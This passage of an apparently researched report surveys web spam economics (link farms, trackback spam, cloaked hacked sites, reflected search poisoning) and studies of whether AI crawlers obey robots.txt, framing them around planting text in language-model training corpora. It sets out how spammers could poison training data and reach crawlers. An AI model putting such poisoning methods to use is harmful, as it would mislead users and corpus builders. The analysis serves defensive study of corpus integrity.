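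The group suspected that a spammer could make money even if the spam was quickly removed, by putting large, conspicuous links on popular articles and collecting as many clicks as possible in the minute or two before an editor reacted. They tried it in July 2010. Bayer describes the two waves of edits in *Large scale vandalism revealed to be "study" by university researcher*. The first put "Want to be inches larger?" in big letters at the top of many articles, and the second congratulated readers on being Wikipedia's billionth user and invited them to collect a prize. The links led to an online pharmacy that the researchers had built. It looked like a real shop, but its checkout didn't work, so they could count attempted purchases without taking any money.

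West, Hayati and colleagues report in *Spamming for Science* that three accounts posted 341 links, which lasted 93 seconds on average. About 14,000 people saw the links, and the pharmacy received 6,307 visits and eight attempted purchases worth $1,940. The links earned no credit in search, but each brought an average of about 18 visits and $5.69 in attempted purchases. The researchers concluded that revenue would have comfortably exceeded the cost of posting, at least at first.

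With only eight purchases, two or three fewer would have changed the total considerably. The number of viewers is an estimate from public page counts. The click rate of about 45% depended heavily on the deceptive messages, which worked far better than plainer ones. *On the Value of Wikipedia as a Gateway to the Web* (Piccardi et al., 2021) found that readers clicked official links in Wikipedia's infoboxes, the fact panels beside its articles, about 2.5% of the time. A real spammer would have needed a steady supply of new accounts, because administrators blocked the ones in the experiment. The researchers had not asked Wikipedia for permission, and their university's ethics board approved the work only afterwards.

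The experiment does show that Wikipedia links still had some value after nofollow. Readers can follow a link even if a search engine ignores it. Piccardi and colleagues found that readers of English Wikipedia clicked ordinary links to other websites 43 million times in one month.

Blog spam earned far fewer clicks. In a second experiment in *Spamming for Science*, researchers at Curtin University in Australia used XRumer, a program that spammers use to post automatically, to post links to their fake pharmacy on 66,226 blogs and forums. Filters and moderators stopped most of the links, and 7,772 appeared in public. Over a month the pharmacy received 2,059 visits and three attempted purchases. That is at most about one visit for every four links. The rate was probably lower, because more of the visits came from another trick, in which XRumer gave the pharmacy's address as the page it had come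 from so that the address would appear in the sites' visitor logs.

Even so, three sales might have been enough to cover the cost of the spam. At the illustrative price of $0.0001 per attempt, trying each site once would cost $6.62, so the spammer would break even by making $2.21 on each sale, excluding the price of the software. This fits Tweney's explanation of why spammers carried on. If clicks alone cover the cost, any search credit from unmarked blogs or influence on a language model is extra profit.

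Spam comments on abandoned blogs would probably leave more text in a training corpus than short-lived spam on busy Wikipedia articles. A message that lasts 93 seconds on Wikipedia can reach many readers, but a crawler would save it only if it visited the page during that time. Almost nobody reads a comment on an abandoned blog, but it may stay there for years, through many crawls.

### Rankings and the change of 2019

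Nofollow looks more successful at protecting search rankings, although the evidence comes almost entirely from Google. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Thoughts On Link Building Through Comment Spamming* reproduces a January 2011 statement in which Google still said that nofollow links "do not pass PageRank and are not used in our ranking algorithms".

That describes how the system worked but doesn't measure how much cleaner the results became. Spammers could make up for lost links by posting on old blogs without nofollow or building their own blogs. To measure the effect, someone would have to track pages that depended on comment links and compare their search positions before and after January 2005. Google could have done this, but it does not seem to have published such a study. When Wikipedia adopted nofollow, Cutts (2007) wrote in *What did I miss last week?* that he did not expect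 the change to affect Google's rankings very much. He also thought Wikipedia would probably find ways to remove nofollow from links it trusted. Four years later, West and colleagues found nofollow on every outgoing Wikipedia link.

Several people who replied to Mullenweg in 2007 thought he was judging nofollow by the wrong result. They argued that it was there to protect search engines and that bloggers had other tools for protecting themselves. One also claimed that without nofollow, spammers would have put more effort into on-topic comments that are hard to tell from real ones. That claim is harder to test but plausible, since a link that keeps earning credit is worth more the longer it survives, which gives a spammer reason to write something a moderator would leave alone. Someone who wants to influence a language model has the same motive, because the planted words have to get past a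 moderator and then past the corpus builder's filters.

Google began treating nofollow as a hint for ranking in September 2019 and for crawling and indexing on March 1, 2020. It explained that the words in a link help describe the page it points to, and that looking at all links, including those marked nofollow, makes unnatural patterns easier to spot. Mason had partly anticipated this in 2006, when he wrote that so many blogs and wikis were using nofollow that he would not be surprised if Google one day treated a marked link as a mildly good sign.

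Google also responded to the worry that the change would encourage spammers. It said many sites already used moderation tools and human review, and called nofollow and the newer `ugc` label "a further deterrent". But spammers can't tell which marked links Google now counts, so they can no longer assume that a marked link will earn no credit. It is as hard to tell whether the change increased spam as it is to measure the effect of the original launch, because both applied to everyone at once.

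After 14 years, nofollow was on a great many links that had nothing to do with spam, including every Wikipedia citation that links to another website. A corpus builder who used nofollow as a filter would therefore lose Wikipedia's references as well as some helpful blog comments.

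## Measurements of search-spam businesses and of what disrupted them

Besides posting links in comments, search spammers built their own networks of sites, broke into other people's sites, and paid specialists for links and visitors. Several research groups studied these businesses between 2005 and 2019, and a few observed interventions by search engines, trademark owners or the police. Most of those interventions set the spammers back by days or weeks. Losing a source of income hurt them more, although the best evidence for that comes from a single network.

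### Link farms and the trade in links

In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) used a mathematical model to work out how much a spammer can gain from links between pages the spammer owns. The paper is not a field study, but its model helps to explain why spammers began trading links.

Suppose that a spammer has 100 pages that nobody else links to. In the PageRank formula given earlier, with d at 0.85, each gets the minimum score of 0.15. If all 100 link only to the spammer's pharmacy, and the pharmacy links to nothing, the pharmacy's score is

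0.15 + 100 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 12.9

The pharmacy can do better by linking back to the 100 pages, which then return part of what it gives them. Score shrinks by 15% each time it follows a link, so 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, survives the round trip. The pharmacy ends up with

12.9 / (1 − 0.85²) = 46.5

Now a second spammer with an identical farm offers to cooperate. The two pharmacies link to each other and stop linking to their own helper pages. Each then receives 85% of the other's score after one step instead of two, and both reach

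12.9 / (1 − 0.85) = 86

That is 85% more than either had alone, and neither spammer had to build another page.

A larger alliance can leave some members worse off. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a ring of ten farms of 1,000 to 10,000 pages each, in which the largest farm would score higher alone. Its owner might leave or charge the others for staying. A farm is therefore valuable to people other than its owner, who can make a living from it without having anything else to sell.

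Private blog networks are link farms made to look like unrelated blogs. Van Goethem, Miramirkhani and colleagues (2019), in *Purchased Fame*, examined more than 50,000 websites and found thousands in such networks. Other suppliers sell links on sites they don't own. BuzzFeed News found online marketplaces and consultants selling links that hackers had inserted into the sites of churches, charities and journalists, among others.

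Link buyers may not know where their links come from. An unknown party took over the old web address of a publication called The Morningside Post and used it to place links. When Gizmodo investigated, SkySnap, one company that benefited, replied that it might have bought its link "as part of a batch" and could not know the sources of all the links to its site.

This division of labour could carry over to training data quite easily. A pharmacy that wants a chatbot to recommend it doesn't need to know anything about crawls or filters if it can pay someone who already controls thousands of pages. The supplier would have to write better text than a link farm needs, but could use the same sites.

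### Millions of trackbacks for one small blog

Bursztein, Lam and Mitchell (2009), in *TrackBack Spam*, measured automatic posting by running a real blog about information security and recording every false trackback it received between March 2007 and April 2008. The blog had a little over 100 visitors a day and received almost 10 million false trackbacks, with about 90,000 a day at the peak. More than 90% of them came from one campaign.

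The spammers had clearly not looked at the blog they were posting to, which fits Mark Pilgrim's remark that spammers write to blogs without reading them. Their program sent trackbacks to the blog's default address without checking where the blog actually accepted them. For the first few months, it also identified itself as a web browser, although genuine trackbacks come from blogging software.

Bursztein and colleagues traced the spam to stable servers in Russia, some of which had been running for a year and a half without a restart. The spammers evidently felt little need to hide. The researchers had expected the spam to come from hacked home computers, as email spam often did. Email spammers may have had to keep changing machines because email defences were stronger by then.

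All the web addresses in the spam were on nx.cn, the official domain of the Chinese province of Ningxia, where people could open accounts and create pages with few checks. The pages offered fake pornographic videos and asked visitors to install malicious software. Because 97% of the addresses appeared only once, a blocklist of advertised pages would have done little good. The campaign apparently ended when nx.cn began asking new users to solve a Chinese-language CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated sign-ups.

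The spammers could keep replacing their web addresses, but they depended on one careless host. Bursztein and colleagues stopped recording at about the time the campaign ended, so they couldn't tell whether the same people soon returned with another host.

A blog at the University of Texas shows how such a return might look. *Trackback Spambot* (2005) reports that one group of spammers sent it 1,439 trackbacks in February 2005 and 12,871 in June, even though the blogger kept improving the blocking. *Trackback Spam II* (Distler, 2005) reports a counter-attack on spammers who used fixed internet addresses. Their trackbacks fell from 3,769 in August to 59 in October, but new groups with new programs had already appeared. All this happened in the first year of nofollow, but the data come from only one blog, and the blogger's own blocking makes it impossible to isolate any effect nofollow had.

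Trackback spam would have been poor material for influencing a language model. The excerpts that Bursztein and colleagues collected averaged 5.8 words, and a typical one repeated the name of a Power Rangers costume. The posting program could send longer text almost as easily, but someone would have to write it.

### Hacked sites and what they sold

A spammer who breaks into an established site can use its search ranking. In *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013) studied a network of hacked sites that they named GR, after a prefix in its code. After about 40 attempts, they found a site owner who would send them the spammer's program, which they used to infiltrate the network. They watched it from October 2011 to June 2012 and compared their list of hacked sites with Google results they had collected between April and August 2011.

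The program relied on cloaking, which means showing different pages to different visitors. Google's crawler received text and pictures about a popular search topic, with links to other hacked sites. People who clicked through from a Google search went straight to a scam. Everyone else, including the site's owner, saw the original page.

A training crawler such as CCBot would also have received the original page, so this kind of spam would mostly have stayed out of a training corpus. This was a side effect of the operator's focus on Google. The operator could have added another crawler to the program's check with a small change.

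GR was small, averaging 695 active sites. Yet over ten days in April 2011 it accounted for 58% of the cloaked results that Wang and colleagues found in searches for trending topics. It was also badly run. A month after one software update, a third of the sites still had an older version, and GR kept linking for weeks to hacked sites that their owners had cleaned. The operator could tolerate this waste because hardly anyone was interfering. When the researchers told nearly 70 owners that their sites had been hacked, only seven removed the program.

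In *deSEO* (2011), John, Yu and colleagues found at least one malicious link among the top results for 36% of the searches they sampled on Google and Bing. Results for medicine searches were worse. In *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*, Leontiadis, Moore and Christin tracked 218 drug-related searches for nine months in 2010 and 2011 and found that about a third of the results led to hacked sites.

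*A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) extended the same researchers' earlier work to September 2013. It reports that hacked sites that redirected visitors, usually to unlicensed pharmacies, grew from around 30% of results in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012, and averaged 38.8% over roughly three years. Licensed pharmacies made up 0.2% of results.

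Another 7.1% of the results were blog and forum pages that contained drug spam. Nofollow didn't prevent this, because a page can still rank for the words in the spam it hosts. Some spammers were therefore already profiting from the text they posted as well as from their links.

Traffic brokers collected visitors from many hacked sites and passed them on to pharmacies. Leontiadis and colleagues found that, on an average day, the largest connected group in the trade contained about 380 hacked pages but only six brokers and five pharmacies. Some pharmacies received visitors directly from a few hacked pages, without a broker, so the trade included very small operations as well as large specialists.

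Wang, Der and colleagues (2014), in *Search + Seizure*, came closest to measuring what a visitor was worth. Between November 2013 and July 2014 they ran daily searches for 16 categories of goods, mostly single brands such as Louis Vuitton, and found 7,484 shops selling counterfeits. Many of the shops belonged to one of 52 campaigns. To estimate a shop's sales, they placed test orders there some time apart and checked how much the order number had risen.

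One shop selling fake Chanel bags made about one sale for every 151 visits in July and August 2014. Wang and colleagues mention elsewhere that a counterfeit handbag might sell for $250 and cost $20 to make. At that margin, a visit would be worth roughly $1.50 before advertising and delivery costs. The true figure is probably lower, since the shops gave out order numbers before customers paid. Even so, these visitors were much more likely to order than people who clicked on the fake pharmacy links on Wikipedia, where it took nearly 800 visits to get one attempted purchase. Many of the handbag shoppers had searched for something like "cheap louis vuitton" and already wanted to buy.

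### Demotion, warnings and clean-up

Google changed its ranking on February 23, 2011 to push down low-quality pages. In the following month, Leontiadis and colleagues saw redirecting results for drug searches fall by 2.3% and blog and forum spam by 2.7%. But the share of redirecting results was 15.5% higher in June than in April.

Google then gradually stopped telling websites what visitors had searched for, between October 2011 and March 2012. Hacked sites had used this information to decide which visitors to redirect. Redirecting results rose by another 9.9%. Google had announced the change well in advance so that honest sites could prepare, which gave spammers the same notice.

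Redirects finally declined in 2013, after the main browsers also began hiding search terms. As redirects declined, more unlicensed pharmacies appeared directly in the results. Some spammers had also switched to redirects that the researchers' crawler could not detect, but too few to explain the whole decline. Leontiadis and colleagues do not claim that the browser changes caused it.

Faster clean-up also had mixed results. The median time a hacked site stayed in use fell from around 30 days in 2010 to around 15 by late 2013. Over much of the same period, the number of hacked sites per 100 search results rose from about one to nearly four. The spammers apparently made up for shorter lifetimes by hacking more sites. This must have taken some effort, but nobody measured how much.

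Demotion seemed to work when it was severe enough. One counterfeit campaign, which Wang and colleagues call KEY, almost vanished from Google's top 100 results in December 2013. Its orders soon slowed, and then its shops stopped processing orders. The researchers can't tell whether Google had demoted the pages or the operator had given up on them. Pushing results out of the top ten was apparently not enough. Another campaign, MOONKIS, had almost no pages in the top ten during most of March 2014, but it had hundreds in the top 100 and its orders stayed high.

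Warnings were less effective because Google rarely used them. It labelled only 2.5% of the counterfeit results as hacked, and where the researchers could time the label, it took between 13 and 32 days on average to appear. The GR network could get pages into the results for a popular search within 24 hours, while Google needed more than 48 hours to begin catching up. A chatbot that retrieves pages from the same search results would be exposed to the spam in the meantime. A corpus builder has longer to react, since months may pass between a crawl and the finished model, but the extra time helps only if someone rechecks the pages.

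Google could also make old spam harmful to the people who had paid for it. In the MetaFilter forum thread *New Spammer Panic* (December 2013), a commenter asked why links that people had bought were suddenly "the kiss of death". An editor at Boing Boing admitted to enjoying the spammers' discomfort over links in its old comments. A forum thread can't show how common this was. But a link that counts against its buyer is worse for them than one wasted because of nofollow, since the buyer has to find the harmful link and persuade a stranger to remove it.

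### Seized shops and lost income

Trademark owners went after the shops instead. Between February 2012 and July 2014, two firms acting for luxury brands used the courts to seize almost 40,000 web addresses. But Wang and colleagues saw only 290 seizures among the 7,484 shops they found (3.9%).

Costs also favoured the counterfeiters. A new web address costs a few dollars, and seizing one legally can cost 50 to 100 times as much. Brands therefore tended to seize addresses in large batches, often months apart. The operators often responded within days by redirecting their hacked sites to a new shop.

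When a brand seized a fake Abercrombie shop in February 2014, orders there dropped immediately but didn't stop, and the campaign's other shops carried on as before. The fake Chanel shop lost nothing, because its operator had already moved visitors to a second address by the time the first was seized on July 11, 2014.

Payment was more concentrated, and perhaps harder to replace. Wang and colleagues bought goods from 16 shops in 12 campaigns, and only three banks handled the payments, two in China and one in Korea. They suggested putting pressure on the banks but did not test it. Levchenko and colleagues had made a similar case in *Click Trajectories* (2011), which mainly studied goods advertised by email spam.

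The best test of cutting off income was unplanned. In early 2011 the GR network made most of its money from fake antivirus programs, which frighten people into paying to remove viruses they don't have. That summer the fake antivirus business collapsed. Wang, Savage and Voelker attribute this to an FBI operation in June, but the news report they cite has a headline about a "credit card processing shakeup", so payment problems may have mattered as much as the FBI operation.

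GR's hacked sites still appeared in Google's results from July to October, but hardly any of them redirected visitors. The operator tried pirated films, malicious downloads, cheap software and pay-per-click advertising, but never returned to the earlier level of activity. In December the network stopped redirecting visitors.

There are two reasons for caution. GR's active results had already fallen sharply in May, before the FBI acted. After September, the operator moved away from the trending topics the researchers were monitoring, so they may have missed some later activity. Neither explains why the network earned almost nothing from its thousands of visible search results between July and September.

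The loss of income idled the network but didn't destroy it. It reached its largest recorded size, 939 sites, in December 2011, and the operator released new software the following March. In October 2012, Wang and colleagues estimated that it still had more than 2,300 hacked sites. An operator with that many sites and no good product to advertise would have a strong incentive to rent them out or find another use for them.

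### Planting text without a link or a sale

More recent spam depends less on links. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) describes how spammers exploit the search boxes on well-known websites. The results page often repeats whatever the visitor typed, so a spammer can type an advertisement and then get a search engine to index the page, without hacking the site or opening an account. The researchers found more than 11 million distinct advertisements of this kind, for things such as drugs, stolen data and hacking services. The advertisements appeared on tens of thousands of high-ranking sites and in all four search engines studied.

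The count doesn't measure how many people saw the advertisements or bought anything, and it can't be compared with the earlier figures for drug searches. But this spam puts text on a reputable site, which is what someone poisoning a training corpus would want to do. A site owner can disallow the internal search pages in robots.txt, which keeps the advertisements away from training crawlers that obey the file.

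Pressure on banks would still hurt a pharmacy that poisoned training data, because the pharmacy would still need customers to pay. The same pressure would do nothing against someone spreading a political claim, who has no sales for a payment company to block. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found signs of coordinated linking around the websites of Kremlin-aligned "pseudo" think tanks, whose operators sought influence.

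Seizing a shop's web address might work better against poisoned training data than it did against search spam. Counterfeiters recovered quickly from seizures because they controlled the hacked sites that sent them visitors and could redirect those sites to a new shop within days. They couldn't redirect a trained model, which would keep recommending the seized address. A spammer could get around this by promoting a brand name and moving the shop to a new address, as long as customers could find that address through search.

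## Whether AI crawlers obey publisher signals, and which sites block them

A rule in robots.txt can keep planted text out of a training corpus only if crawlers obey it. Most of the large AI companies' training crawlers did so when researchers tested them in 2024 and early 2025. Programs that fetch a page because a chatbot user asked about it obeyed less often, and scrapers without a recognizable name mostly ignored the file. Most corpus builders also discard the marks that publishers put inside a page, along with the rest of the HTML.

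AI companies run separate programs for different kinds of visit. Training crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot collect text for future models. Search crawlers such as OAI-SearchBot build an index that a chatbot can search. User-triggered fetchers such as ChatGPT-User visit a page during a conversation. Only training crawlers feed a training corpus directly, but *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a page fetched for a user could still end up in training data if the company trains on its chat logs.

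### Tests of training crawlers

Liu and colleagues built two small websites and linked to them from their own pages so that crawlers would find them. One site's robots.txt disallowed every crawler, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers by name. Between September 2024 and March 2025, nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted. Seven obeyed, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Common Crawl's CCBot and Meta's training crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's parent company ByteDance, read the file and fetched the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, which puzzled the researchers because they hadn't asked ChatGPT to visit.

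This was an easy test, since a company loses very little when its crawler skips two nearly empty sites. Twelve other crawlers on the researchers' list never visited, so the only evidence about them is what their companies say. Liu and colleagues looked up 24 names that site owners can use in robots.txt to address AI companies. They found that the companies promise to respect the file for 14 of the names, refuse to for one and make no statement about nine. A missing statement is weak evidence of how a crawler behaves, since Meta-ExternalAgent and Bytespider were both among the nine, and of the two only Meta-ExternalAgent obeyed the file.

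Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied far more traffic in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. They changed the robots.txt file on a busy Duke University website every two weeks, making it stricter each time. The first version had almost no restrictions, the second set a 30-second delay between pages, the third allowed access to only one folder, and the fourth disallowed the whole site. The last two versions exempted eight crawlers, including Googlebot, most of them from search engines.

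A crawler's score is roughly the share of its requests that obeyed the rule. When the whole site was closed, the only permitted request was for robots.txt itself, so a crawler that fetched that file and nothing else scored 1.

| Crawler | Purpose | 30-second wait | One folder open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Training | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| ClaudeBot | Training | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
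| Bytespider | Training | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Amazonbot | Search | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Applebot | Search | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| PerplexityBot | Search | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT-User | User request | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

Across all kinds of bots, the average compliance score fell from 0.62 for the 30-second wait to 0.31 and then to 0.26 when the whole site was closed. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules. Training crawlers as a group were an exception, averaging 0.56, 0.35 and 0.77, with the highest compliance when the whole site was closed. The average for the 30-second wait is high partly because many bots already waited that long between pages before being asked, and because a bot that requested only one page automatically scored 1.

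GPTBot's score of 0.31 when one folder was open is harder to explain. It may have been using an old copy of robots.txt, but then it should also have broken some rules after the next change, which closed the whole site, and it broke none.

Applebot seems to have obeyed robots.txt in Liu and colleagues' study but ignored it in Kim and colleagues' study. According to Apple's documentation, Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot if a file names Googlebot but not Applebot. Duke's file allowed Googlebot, which may explain the difference. If so, Applebot's 0.04 reflects an unusual way of reading the file, and it probably also lowered the average for AI search crawlers.

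General-purpose tools scored worst. HeadlessChrome, a browser that runs without a screen, scored 0.01 when the whole site was closed, and python-requests, a common library for fetching pages, also scored 0.01. Anyone can use these tools to collect training text, and a site owner could not tell from the logs what the text was for. Tests of named crawlers therefore cover the companies willing to be identified, which are probably also the most worried about their reputations.

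Some scrapers instead use the name of a well-known bot. Kim and colleagues looked for them by checking which network each visit came from. For example, 99.76% of the visits under GPTBot's name came from Microsoft's network, so a visit from elsewhere was probably fake. They found suspicious visits under the names of 18 bots, but usually only a handful for each. Duke was already filtering out some impostors, so an unprotected site might see more.

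CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, is the source of most open training text, but it does not appear in Kim and colleagues' results by crawler. The evidence that it obeys publisher signals is limited to Liu and colleagues' test on two small sites and Common Crawl's own promise.

### Fetches at a user's request

In November 2024, Liu and colleagues also asked chatbots to visit their closed sites. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant read robots.txt and obeyed it. The researchers then tried apps from ChatGPT's store, many of which use other companies' programs to fetch pages. They identified 23 such programs, and 20 never requested robots.txt. Only one read the file and obeyed it.

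In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues report that ChatGPT-User violated their robots.txt file in March 2025. They had used the file to disallow one folder on their own server, then asked ChatGPT to summarize a page in that folder. According to the server's log, ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt and, within the same second, the disallowed page. OpenAI said in its documentation at the time that ChatGPT-User respected robots.txt.

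These apparently contradictory results may depend on how much of the site was closed. ChatGPT-User obeyed when Liu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues closed a whole site, but it broke the rules when Cui and colleagues closed one folder and when Kim and colleagues left only one folder open. Three studies are too few to establish this pattern, and ClaudeBot obeyed Duke's partial rules. If the pattern is real, an owner who closes only the comment pages gets less protection than one who closes the whole site.

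Cui and colleagues also asked ChatGPT for current prices and rankings from five websites that barred ChatGPT-User. ChatGPT answered correctly 36% to 60% of the time, depending on the site. They treat this as evidence that it had visited the sites, but a film's ranking or a camera's price may well appear elsewhere too.

Companies disagree about whether robots.txt should apply to programs that fetch a page at a user's request. A company can argue that, since the user may open a page that is closed to crawlers, a program acting for that user should be able to as well. Perplexity states that its user-triggered fetcher does not follow robots.txt. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, reports that most such fetchers ignore it, and advises site owners who want to stop them to refuse the request at the server.

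Some search crawlers also collect text for training. Google-Extended and Apple's equivalent, Applebot-Extended, are names that site owners can use in robots.txt to opt out of AI training, not separate crawlers. Googlebot fetches the page either way, and Google decides afterwards what to do with it, so owners can't tell from their logs whether Google respected their choice. Fox warns that owners can also drop out of search by mistake, since Cloudflare's setting for blocking AI training also blocks Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot.

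### Restricted text in models and corpora

Server logs can show which pages a crawler fetched, but not whether those pages were used to train a model. To test whether restricted pages had reached the models, Cui and colleagues took sentences from websites that barred the relevant AI companies' crawlers, choosing sentences with almost no other matches on Google. They gave a model one sentence from an article and asked for the next. If the answer had enough of the same words in the same order as the original, they counted the original sentence as memorized.

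Out of 1,796 sentences, this gave 112 matches for Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, 95 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, 65 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 33 for Cohere's Command-R. The four counts add up to 305, but the figure in the paper's text is 382.

The matches do not show that any crawler disobeyed a publisher's signal. All 1,796 sentences date from before May 10, 2023. OpenAI announced GPTBot that August, and Google introduced Google-Extended in September. The companies could have collected every sentence before site owners could refuse them by name. They could also have got the text from Common Crawl, from a data broker or under a licence, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge.

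The prompt is also a problem because it listed words that the answer had to include, beginning with the words of the missing sentence. A model that had never seen the article could sometimes score well just by putting those words in a sensible order. Cui and colleagues report that their method produced no false matches in a check on OPT, an open model, but they used a different procedure for open models. The sample is also narrow, since 13 of the 14 websites belong to Advance, which owns Condé Nast and a chain of local news sites.

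Cui and colleagues also searched FineWeb for pages from 108 websites whose terms of service or similar policies forbid AI training. They found 197,151 pages from 75 of the sites. This is good evidence that publishers' wishes go unmet, but weaker evidence that crawlers break rules, because crawlers don't read terms of service and only about a fifth of the sites fully disallowed CCBot in robots.txt.

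Many site owners also block one crawler but let another collect the same pages. Cui and colleagues found 1,583 websites, including that of the academic publisher Elsevier, whose robots.txt files blocked OpenAI's GPTBot from the whole site but placed no restrictions on Common Crawl's CCBot. OpenAI could obey these files and still get the pages from Common Crawl. Another 74 websites, including weather.com, had written `Disallow: *` where they needed `Disallow: /`. Common software for reading robots.txt treats that line as allowing access to everything.

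### Nofollow when crawlers look for links

None of these three studies tested nofollow. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't follow nofollow links, and Common Crawl states that if it ever did, it would use them only to discover pages and would not record which page contained them. The archive would then not show that a spammer's page had been linked from a blog comment, information that might have been useful for later filtering.

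A test would be simple. A researcher could publish a page, link to it only with nofollow and see which crawlers request it.

### Signals made for training

Robots.txt specifies whether a crawler may fetch a page, so it is an awkward way to specify how the text may be used later. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (RFC 9969; Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) summarizes a September 2024 meeting of publishers, AI companies and engineers about this problem. One participant said that "robots.txt is broken and we broke it".

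Participants were especially concerned that a crawler reads the owner's preference when it visits, but someone else may train a model on the page months later and for another purpose. Once a model has been trained on a page, nobody can remove that page's influence for some uses and keep it for others. Owners also change their minds, and text collected before they had heard of language models usually carries no preference. Participants complained most about having no way to check whether anyone complied.

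They also discussed pages with several authors. A comment section can't easily carry a separate preference for each commenter, and the site's administrator usually controls robots.txt. This is a drawback for commenters who want to keep their words out of training, but it makes little difference to spammers, who want to be included.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, has since worked on a way to separate fetching from use. In a blog post, the IETF argues that publishers should be able to state what their content may be used for, rather than which tools a programmer may use on it, since search engines now use AI at many stages. Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, propose a new line for robots.txt called Content-Usage. The line `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` asks that a site's pages not be used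 for training, but it doesn't stop crawlers from fetching them. An owner can add a path to set a different preference for one folder. A blogger could use this to keep a guestbook in search results and out of training corpora:

`Content-Usage: /guestbook/ train-ai=n`

This would be the closest thing yet to a signal against training on third-party content, but like the rest of robots.txt, it identifies content only by its URL.

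A page is covered by the preference in force when the crawler fetches it. If the blogger adds the guestbook line a year later, it takes effect only after the crawler reads the new robots.txt and fetches the guestbook again. Copies in older dumps keep their old status. A corpus builder would also have to know what the preference was when each copy was fetched. That may be feasible, because Common Crawl keeps the robots.txt files it collects, and Liu and colleagues used them to reconstruct two years of rules for 40,455 sites. Illyes and Thomson also let a server send the preference in a header with the page, which is easier to store with the text.

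Content-Usage is not yet a standard. A newer draft, *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), keeps both methods and expires in February 2027 unless someone replaces or approves it.

The large AI companies have meanwhile backed a simpler scheme. On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would support a shared name in robots.txt that stands for AI training in general. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, gives an example from the proposal, which Anthropic's Kevin Kelley wrote:

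```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This refuses training on the whole site except the press kit. An owner has to add the group because a rule for all crawlers (`User-Agent: *`) doesn't count as a training preference under the scheme.

The companies start at different times, and some have given no date:

- OpenAI aims to begin "in the coming months" and will keep its existing crawler controls, according to OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*.
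- Google (2026) recorded its intention to support the signal in its developer documentation, without a date. Digital Matters' *Google's Shared AI Training Control* (2026) gives the start as 2027.
- Microsoft will stop treating its older NoArchive and NoCache tags as an AI opt-out on March 1, 2027, so owners who rely on them have to switch by then, as Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, explains.
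- An Anthropic engineer said that the company had started building support, according to Kessler (2026), in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*, who mentions no launch date in connection with that statement.

On November 1, Sasson wrote that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were not yet honouring the signal. Its scope will also vary. Rijo reports that at Google it will cover both training and "grounding", in which Gemini retrieves pages to support an answer. A site owner who uses the signal to object only to training may therefore also have their site left out of some of Gemini's answers.

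Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, complains that the announcements left out how they relate to the standards work already under way. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, notes that publishers will still depend on the companies to honour the token. The token should reduce mistakes, since site owners will need to know one name instead of a long and changing list of crawlers, but it does nothing about scrapers that ignore robots.txt.

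### Which sites block AI crawlers

Liu and colleagues followed 40,455 popular sites and found that hardly any named an AI crawler in robots.txt at the end of 2022. The number rose quickly after OpenAI announced GPTBot. By late 2024, 12% to 14% of the largest sites fully disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% to 10% of the rest.

How quickly sites listed a crawler depended partly on whether the company had disclosed it. Cui and colleagues found that popular sites that eventually listed GPTBot took a median of 27 days after its announcement. For anthropic-ai, which Anthropic had not documented, the median was 209 days after its first sighting.

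News publishers block AI crawlers much more often than other sites do. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, reports in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that 41.3% of the sites it crawled disallow CCBot, 38.5% disallow Bytespider and about 38% disallow GPTBot. By contrast, fewer than one in ten misinformation sites disallowed any AI crawler in the comparison described earlier.

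Liu and colleagues found 79 sites that explicitly allowed GPTBot. A few were popular right-wing misinformation sites, which the researchers suspect may want to spread their claims through language models. Others were shops that may hope to attract customers. Publishers with licensing deals also allowed it, so allowing the crawler isn't evidence that a site plans to poison training data.

These percentages count sites, so they don't measure the make-up of a training corpus. A large newspaper may have more pages than hundreds of small misinformation sites combined, and filters may remove much of what the open sites offer. Text from blocked publishers can still enter a corpus through older dumps, copies on other sites or licences. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 of the sites that Liu and colleagues followed removed their restrictions on GPTBot, many of them after their owners had signed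 deals with OpenAI. The difference in blocking is a reason to expect more misinformation among freshly crawled pages, but finding out how much would require examining a corpus.

Surveys of robots.txt also miss many sites that block crawlers by refusing their requests. Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites under the names of two Anthropic crawlers and under an ordinary browser's name. At least 14% blocked the crawlers but not the browser. Only 35 of those 1,433 sites also named the crawlers in robots.txt, so a survey of those files would have counted nearly all the others as open to Anthropic.

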